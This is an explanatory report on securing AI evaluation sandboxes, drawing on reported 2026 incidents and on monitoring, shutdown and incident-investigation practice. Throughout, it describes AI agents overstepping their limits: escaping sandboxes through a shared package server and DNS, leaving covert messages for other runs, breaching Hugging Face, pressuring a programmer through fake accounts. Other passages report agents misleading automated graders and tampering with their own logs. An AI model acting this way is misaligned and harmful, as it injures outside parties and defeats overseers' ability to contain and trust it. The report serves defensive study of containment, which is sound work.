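In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026) argues that the real problem is our inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one, which such tests address. An evaluator can learn what a sandbox's designers intended by reading its settings, but not whether the sandbox would hold. A sandbox that contained last year's model may also fail to contain a newer one.

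### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls the virtual machine, but to reach the host it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). When an OpenAI agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox in July 2026, it got out through the package server and did not need to attack the hypervisor.

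Ordinary virtual machines are a weaker barrier than many evaluators assumed. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine. The tester had suspected the model would succeed but was struck by how often it did and by its methods. The explanation was the attack surface, which is all the code an attacker can send input to. Even giving the virtual machine a display adds code with flaws to exploit.

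A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. It typically has no display and imitates only a few simple devices, so an agent has less code to attack. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of Firecracker, which puts each workload in its own lightweight virtual machine. They nevertheless built SplitBench on Docker containers so that existing benchmarks would run unchanged, and many evaluators probably keep containers for the same reason. The Trail of Bits result doesn't directly apply to microVMs, but it shows that a separate kernel isn't enough by itself.

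James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed a much stricter design, a hypervisor architecture called Guillotine (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It would have no network connection, enforce its limits in hardware and include fail-safes much like the containment structures of a nuclear power plant. Guillotine is meant to hold the AI model itself, whereas most harnesses run the model elsewhere and sandbox only its tools. An evaluator who uses a company's model over the internet couldn't disconnect the test completely, because the agent needs a reply from the model at every step.

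### Network rules inside and around the sandbox

Separate network rules are needed to limit which addresses an agent may contact, whether it runs in a container or a microVM. In the library task, a rule inside the sandbox could allow connections only to the target and the package mirror, which would stop the program from contacting the outside website directly. But an agent that takes control of the machine enforcing the rule can remove it. After the July events, OpenAI added controls to keep agents and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

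A rule can also miss traffic that designers don't think of as a connection. Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numerical address for a website's name, and a sandbox with no web access may still allow these lookups. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach a chatbot outside the sandbox. A lookup service that answered only for approved internal names and forwarded nothing to outside servers would have prevented this.

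Evaluators can enforce a separate set of rules around the whole cluster, on machines that the agent doesn't control. In July, OpenAI's outer rules blocked direct connections to the internet but let agents reach the package server, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI calls such indirect routes transitive, and lists shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links among the places they can occur. To find them, an evaluator has to check what each permitted service can reach, and what those systems can reach in turn.

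OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. Suppose an agent gets past each of two barriers in one run out of 100. It would get past both in one run out of 10,000 if the barriers are independent, but in one run out of 100 if the same stolen administrator password opens both.

Even if the barriers are independent, the one-in-10,000 figure is too optimistic when later runs can use what earlier runs gained. On July 19, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server, without having to break that barrier again. In that case, extra layers mainly give evaluators time, which helps only if they notice a failed layer and repair it before the next one fails.

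An agent can also learn a lot from inside a sandbox. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, AISI blocked all outside network access except internal relays to language models. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

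The names, addresses and old files that evaluators leave in a sandbox would help an agent attack the surrounding systems, and they also suggest to the agent that it is being tested. Least privilege should therefore cover them, even when they grant no new permissions.

### Giving supporting services less access

OpenAI's package server caused the most damage because many runs shared it and it could do far more than serve packages. Evaluators can apply least privilege to such a service, starting with the login.

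If each run has its own login, an evaluator can cut off one run without stopping the others. The login should also expire soon after the run ends. On July 9, agents obtained access tokens from OpenAI's rebuilt server without logging in, and those tokens were valid for a year. Tokens that lasted an hour would have been much less useful to later runs. *17,600 Actions*, a post from Docker, which sells container software, recommends separating read permission from write permission and limiting each login to the operation it is for.

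A read-only login doesn't always prevent an agent from writing, however. Some servers keep a visible record of the requests they receive, so an agent can leave a message for others by including it in a request. OpenAI found that agents in training had used shared infrastructure in this way. In its illustration, an agent appears to be requesting a page, but the web address contains a question for other agents, which a shared index page then stores.

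A separate package store for each run would prevent this. The evaluator fills it before the run with the packages the task is likely to need, gives it no internet connection and deletes it afterwards. Agents in other runs have no access to it, and an agent that takes it over gains very little. But separate stores take up extra storage, and the evaluator has to predict which packages an agent will want. If the library task's agent needs a scanning tool that nobody included, it may fail for a reason unrelated to its hacking skill.

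The model provider's key should also stay outside the sandbox. An agent program running inside the sandbox can send its model requests to a relay outside, which adds the key and forwards each request to the provider. The relay should refuse requests for anything except a model's reply, so that the agent can't use the provider's file storage or web search. The relay is a shared service, so its designers have to expect attacks on it.

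### What an allowlist cannot control

An allowlist specifies the destinations an agent may contact. It stops the program in the library task from reaching an unrelated website. But as with the package mirror, it doesn't limit what an agent does at a permitted address.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website to send instructions to the Hugging Face servers they had taken over. The servers collected the instructions from the dataset and put their results there. A rule that let those servers contact only Hugging Face would have allowed all of this traffic.

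Agents also found unexpected uses for services that seem harmless. In one run, an agent retrieved information by having a public screenshot service capture web pages and then reading the images. Someone who allowlisted the service would probably have assumed that it could only produce pictures.

Controlling what an agent does at a permitted address requires a relay that can parse the requests. For packages, the relay could allow only downloads of listed versions and check that each file's contents match a known fingerprint. This is more work than listing addresses, because someone has to write rules for every service and update them when the service changes. Houlamy and colleagues found that none of the evaluation frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents misuse of permitted access.

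When an agent connects to a website over an encrypted connection, a filter between them can usually identify the site but not read the agent's requests. A relay can read them only if the evaluator makes the encrypted connection end at the relay. The relay then handles everything the agent sends unencrypted, including any passwords, which makes it a more valuable target.

### What evaluators changed

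OpenAI began emergency measures on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut back the agents' connections to the web cache and required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM. At first it denied all outbound network access. It also blocked the package server and later removed it from that environment, which went further than the early July rebuild that had failed within days.

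OpenAI's August report lists longer-term measures under the repeated heading "Changes made", though some were unfinished. The report describes technical controls that block high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service that some of them need. Other research workloads can fetch live pages through that service only with case-by-case approval. OpenAI was still restricting outbound access across its clusters, isolating or replacing supporting services, and developing tools that use its own models to test containment.

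Keeping a cached service could let agents repeat their misuse of the web cache in May if the service contacts outside websites. If it only returns pages that OpenAI has already stored, an agent can't use it to log in to a website or upload a file. If it fetches a page live, the agent's request may reach the outside site, so the service again has to check each request to prevent misuse.

OpenAI adopted a broader rule after the September DNS case. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. This closes a gap in the case-by-case approach, since the agents that wrote the first notes on the package server in May were in training runs, not hacking tests.

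AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it had a different problem to fix. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute has completed the three changes it promised: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI calls this a first phase and says it can now resume most of its evaluations, which implies that some remain on hold.

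Reassessing test design matters as much as controlling the network. When a faulty prompt makes a challenge look impossible, restricting internet access protects outsiders from the agent, but the agent still has the same reason to look for a way around the task inside the test.

The Australian government published general guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on November 12. It covers tests of hacking ability and of AI for cyber defense, especially tests where agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or where evaluators have switched off a model's safeguards. Its definition of a testing harness includes the supporting infrastructure, so evaluators would have to secure a package server too.

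The guidance tells organizations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also tells them to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials they can revoke quickly, and practice emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's Siren results support that warning, since written rules greatly reduced how often agents left their sandboxes but did not always stop them.

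| Source | Reported as in place | Unfinished or only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | MicroVMs required and package server removed in the affected environment | – |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | High-risk workloads barred from the internet, except for a cached service | Tighter limits across research clusters; safer supporting services; automated containment tests |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No live internet access in frontier training; models continually test containment | – |
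| AISI, October 2026 | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; reassessed test design | Later phases of the security work |
| Australian guidance, November 2026 | – | Threat modelling; limited permissions; short-lived credentials; practiced shutdowns |

The middle column contains the organizations' own descriptions of their work. Attacks by outside testers would give better evidence that the new controls hold.

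### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examined this question in a post at the end of September. Green assesses other people's arguments and does not write as an AI safety researcher. The post includes points that support each side.

The best case for sandboxing starts from the faults in OpenAI's sandbox. Green criticizes the company for not acting on the warning signs in May, and for rebuilding the package server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Because the sandbox had these faults, its defeat is weak evidence that agents could defeat a better one. An evaluator could give each run its own microVM and package store, block outside lookups, and share nothing between runs.

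Such a sandbox would also work the same way whatever the agent believes or intends. That is a considerable advantage over instructions, which Mythos 5 sometimes ignored in AISI's experiments.

The argument against relying on sandboxes applies even if no agent breaks out. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green compares the July message board to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and agents that read the instructions changed their behavior. Green argues that a worm needs only text that can take over an agent and an agent that will pass the text on. Personal AI agents that read and write email, chat messages and shared documents would provide both.

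OpenAI's alignment researchers have since shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions like these, according to Green, though nobody has seen such a worm outside experiments. The worm could spread even if every agent in the chain stayed inside its sandbox and used only the channels its owner had approved. A stronger hypervisor wouldn't help, because it can't distinguish a harmful message from an ordinary one.

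This objection is much stronger for agents in daily use than for agents in tests. A personal assistant that can't read or send messages is of little use, so its owner has to leave that channel open. Separate runs of a hacking test don't need to communicate, and an evaluator can remove whatever they share. Sandboxing could therefore be enough to contain a model in a well-designed test but not when the same model is used as a product.

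Even an isolated test produces output that a person or another system reads, such as the run records that ExploitGym's AI judges review. OpenAI found that its agents had printed text meant to mislead automated graders and had tried to tamper with their own message logs. None of the observed attempts to alter tool-use records changed what OpenAI's graders and monitors saw. Evaluators should still treat a run's record as untrusted input, particularly if the system reading it can use tools.

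The September DNS case is a further reason for caution because it came two months after OpenAI's emergency measures, when the company had every reason to look for remaining routes. Cutting all of a sandbox's connections is hard in practice because a large research system has many that nobody thinks of as internet access. Sandboxing can probably contain current agents in a small, purpose-built test, but there is much less evidence that a company can contain them across tens of thousands of runs that share its research infrastructure.

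### What an offline test misses

Evaluators allowed internet access because human attackers use it to look up documentation and search for leaked passwords. A test that prevents this may make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. AISI describes allowing access as common practice in frontier evaluations.

How much an offline test misses depends on what it is meant to measure. In ExploitGym, restricting the network makes the test safer and also improves measurement, because it keeps agents from looking up published exploits. An offline test of a complete attack on a company misses more, because finding information about the target is part of the skill being tested.

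Evaluators can replace some of what an agent would get from the internet by loading common tools into the sandbox's package store and supplying saved copies of manuals and vulnerability databases. They can also make the targets more realistic. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own simulated networks because the challenges were too simple and rarely represented a defender watching for intruders. The simulated networks have several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software, none of which needs an outside connection.

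Saved pages can't fully replace a live connection, because an agent may need a manual that nobody saved or information published yesterday. An evaluator could estimate part of this loss by running the same tasks with no reference material and then with a large saved collection. If the agent passes 30 of 100 tasks without the collection and 45 with it, access to information matters, and the score of 30 is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. If the two scores are close, a live connection may add little, at least for finding information of that kind.

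Skills that involve other people are the hardest to test offline. In AISI's July test, for example, a Mythos 5 agent pressured a programmer through fake accounts. Simulating the programmer is safer, but the simulation may be easier or harder to fool than a real person, and the agent may realize that the person isn't real. Evaluators could instead recruit volunteers to play the maintainers and employees in a closed network, which would cost more and allow fewer runs. They can't solve the problem by restoring the internet connection, because the agent could then reach people who have not agreed to take part.

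An offline score is therefore best read as a measure of what the agent achieved with the material it had. An attacker with internet access would have at least as much to work with, so a high score is good evidence of danger, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety, especially if users will connect the product to the internet.

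## Recording, watching and stopping an evaluation

Sandbox restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but evaluators still have to notice when one fails and stop the run. OpenAI received three alerts about its agents between June 27 and July 19, 2026, and only the last led it to shut down the evaluation. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its first alert, but by then its agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

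### What different records show

Suppose the agent in the library task breaks into the library machine, finds an internet connection there, and copies files from a stranger's server. The transcript would contain the commands the agent requested and perhaps its reasons. The network filter's log would show a connection to an unfamiliar address. Evaluators can also keep identity logs, which list the operations each login requested. They can also run host sensors, which are programs on the machine underneath the sandbox that report events such as a process gaining administrator rights.

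| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's tool calls, their results and sometimes its reasoning | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Network log | Which addresses a sandbox contacted, when, and how much data moved | The purpose, and the contents if the connection is encrypted |
| Identity log | Which login requested which operation | Which run was responsible, if several share a login |
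| Host sensor | New programs and changes of privilege on the machine | The agent's reasons |
| Grading evidence | The submitted work, the test output and the version of the grader | How the agent produced the work |

Comparing records can reveal problems that don't appear in any single record. If the transcript contains three package downloads but the mirror's log has 3,000 requests from the same run, either a program the agent started is still running or the transcript is incomplete.

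Evaluators who save the evidence used for grading can recompute a verdict after finding a fault in the grader. For example, when a bug invalidated all earlier results on the Inspect version of CyberGym, evaluators who had kept the inputs the agents produced could have tested them again without paying for new runs. But if the tests ran in a container the agent controlled, the agent may have forged the saved test output, and recomputing the verdict from it would repeat the mistake.

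A record is weaker evidence if the agent's environment can write to it. An agent that controls its container can delete or rewrite the logs there, so a log that looks innocent could be one the agent has edited. A log outside the sandbox is better, but it still contains results that came from the agent's machine. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records. OpenAI concluded that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas Greenblatt reported small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. Network and host records kept on separate machines would help investigators settle this disagreement. Monitoring tools need protection too, since the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the ones OpenAI uses.

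### OpenAI's three alerts

On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep, a scan of many machines for open ports. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package mirror as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in a hacking test are expected to scan for openings, so the staff may have thought the alert meant the test was working normally. They apparently had not yet discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the mirror the evening before. The agents kept using that access for another week.

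The next warning began late on July 4, when the mirror stopped working, and a monitoring alert followed on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorized user account, programs that agents had installed and other signs that someone had taken over the mirror. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7 but does not say who approved the restart.

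According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or recognize the importance of the contact between agents. But the responders on June 27 had known about the board, and another internal team had seen activity on it in May. If the leaders saw only a compromised server, it was reasonable to plan to repair it and restart the evaluation. If they had known that agents in separate runs were sharing attacks, they would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluation off until they had isolated the runs.

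Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's chronology lists no further alert until July 19. At 12:03 UTC that day, the security tool flagged unusual requests from identities associated with the mirror. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The agents had read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and taken control of the computer running the mirror at 15:59, so a stop within two hours of the alert would have come before both.

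Nothing in the July 19 alert pointed to Hugging Face, and OpenAI made that connection only the next day. The alert protected OpenAI's own systems to some extent but came six days too late to protect Hugging Face.

### AISI's alert

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute reports that the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change it had proposed to a real software project. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert.

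AISI's staff could see that the agent had targeted a real person, which made their decision easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced on June 27. OpenAI's responders had evidence of misuse only within the company. But they knew agents had found an unintended way to communicate and a path to other systems, which was reason enough to pause a hacking test.

AISI responded quickly to the attack but was slow to detect it. The unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch evaluations. Detection was also partly luck, because the agent had used the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that attacked people over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

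### Monitoring reasoning and tool calls

The alerts at both organizations came from systems that monitor machines and networks. Those systems can't show whether an agent thinks it is breaking the rules, but the agent's written reasoning sometimes can. Greenblatt found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Someone reading that reasoning during the run would have had much less doubt about whether the activity was part of the test.

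Before July, OpenAI used AI models to monitor reasoning mainly when its staff used agents for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the system uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity, followed by several stages of automated investigation. The monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

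Monitoring needs to cover sequences of actions because every step of an attack can look ordinary by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during internal use, behaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

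OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, because staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue. As of its August report, OpenAI was still developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page. By November, it had automated the response to one event. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

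OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had revised that monitoring after learning what the agents did. The estimate also covers only when a page would have gone out, not whether staff would have acted on it, and the staff who received the June 27 alert let the run continue.

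OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate with this estimate, although the rate largely determines whether the 30-minute rule is practical. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100, an experiment with 40,000 runs produces 400 false alarms, which take staff 200 hours to investigate at half an hour each. Staff with that workload may start dismissing alerts too easily or ask for a less sensitive monitor.

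Monitoring an agent's reasoning also works only while the agent keeps writing down what it intends. The experiment by Baker and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless can teach it to hide its intentions. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

AISI's new live monitoring is similarly meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. For this to work, evaluators have to define the scope clearly enough for software to check. AISI's July instructions set no limits on internet use, so a live monitor would have needed its own limits.

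### From a decision to a halt

Once someone decides to stop a run, the harness has to act quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

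Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so an agent can't keep running by disabling it. But because Control Room covers every frontier research job at OpenAI, an ordinary fault could interrupt all of that research.

The times that OpenAI and AISI report are hard to compare because they start at different points and only some describe real events.

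| Interval | Length | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 19: from the alert until staff began stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Logged times |
| AISI, July 28: from the alert until all runs had ended | Within 1 hour | Account of a real response |
| OpenAI: from a monitor's finding to a notification | 30 minutes | Goal |
| OpenAI: from a serious alert to a pause, unless staff show it is false | 30 minutes | Internal rule |
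| OpenAI: from a decision to stop a job until its output halts | Up to 35 seconds | Stated performance of the current system |
| OpenAI: from the page that new monitoring would have sent to the Hugging Face breach | More than a day | Retrospective estimate |

If OpenAI met its goal and followed its rule, a little over an hour could pass between a monitor's finding and the halt. People account for nearly all of that time, so eliminating the 35 seconds would make little difference. An hour would still be a large improvement on July 19. It would also have left time to intervene at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to high-level access in several clusters.

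Cutting off the model does not stop programs the agent has already started. In July, agents left programs running on the package mirror and on Hugging Face's servers. Evaluators therefore also need to shut down the containers, revoke the run's logins and isolate any machine the agent reached. They can do this quickly on their own systems, but they have to warn the owner if a program is running on someone else's server.

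### Reading long transcripts

Monitors will miss some cases, so evaluators also read transcripts after a run. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that an average pass rate can hide important details, and that the institute's evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. According to NIST, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could not feasibly read every transcript by hand, so it used AI reviewers to search for cheating.

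AI reviewers make errors too. In the July investigation, Greenblatt found that they had overlooked several altered records. A reviewer can also write a convincing summary that the transcript doesn't support, and someone who reads only the summary couldn't tell.

In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that partly addresses this. It helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose which parts to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. It complements Inspect Scout, AISI's earlier tool for searching transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* notes that transcripts can show why an agent failed as well as how often. The reason for a failure matters for a benchmark's validity, because a failure caused by a broken tool isn't evidence of the agent's skill level.

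### METR's case for independent investigations

Even a complete transcript may not explain why an agent misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would establish what the agent did, how its reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the causes in its training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address them.

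METR keeps a catalogue of incidents, and its May 2026 risk report documented 44. METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. If companies logged their incidents on the same scales, outsiders could see whether serious cases were becoming more common. At present, outsiders mostly learn of the cases a company chooses to announce.

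The argument for investigating is strongest when the same action could have very different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intent. It adds that researchers who looked into alarming behavior have mostly found innocent explanations. But an innocent explanation can also be premature, like the one Anthropic gave for its own incidents and later withdrew.

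Investigators of incidents involving AI agents need records that companies rarely publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that existing reporting systems rely largely on public data and therefore leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. The paper divides the causes of incidents into factors in the system (such as its training data), factors in the context (such as hidden instructions on a website) and the agent's errors of understanding. To tell these apart, it recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

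The practical objections concern time, access and independence. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face case shows the risk of stopping there, because each of the outside team's two return visits led to substantial revisions of its findings. OpenAI had originally given the team two days on its premises before inviting it back.

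METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and interview staff. Such access can conflict with containment, as it did with the persistent model that OpenAI had locked away. It also conflicts with trade secrecy. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI let the team publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning.

Investigators find it hard to be independent when a company can decline to invite them back. Greenblatt and the METR researchers disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI had set the limits of their investigation. In Fortune (2026), the policy specialist Peter Wildeford says the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation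 in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

The United States has no established way to handle serious incidents in testing and training that do not threaten immediate catastrophe (Whitford, 2026, *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*). Meanwhile, companies are writing their own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, includes investigating misalignment incidents in its early guidelines for training. AISI, a government body, said it intended to have METR review its July incident.

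A regulator with legal powers could set the scope and obtain evidence that a company would rather keep private. It would still need people who can interpret the records, enough computing power to search millions of pages, and a secure place to run a model that its developer has restricted.
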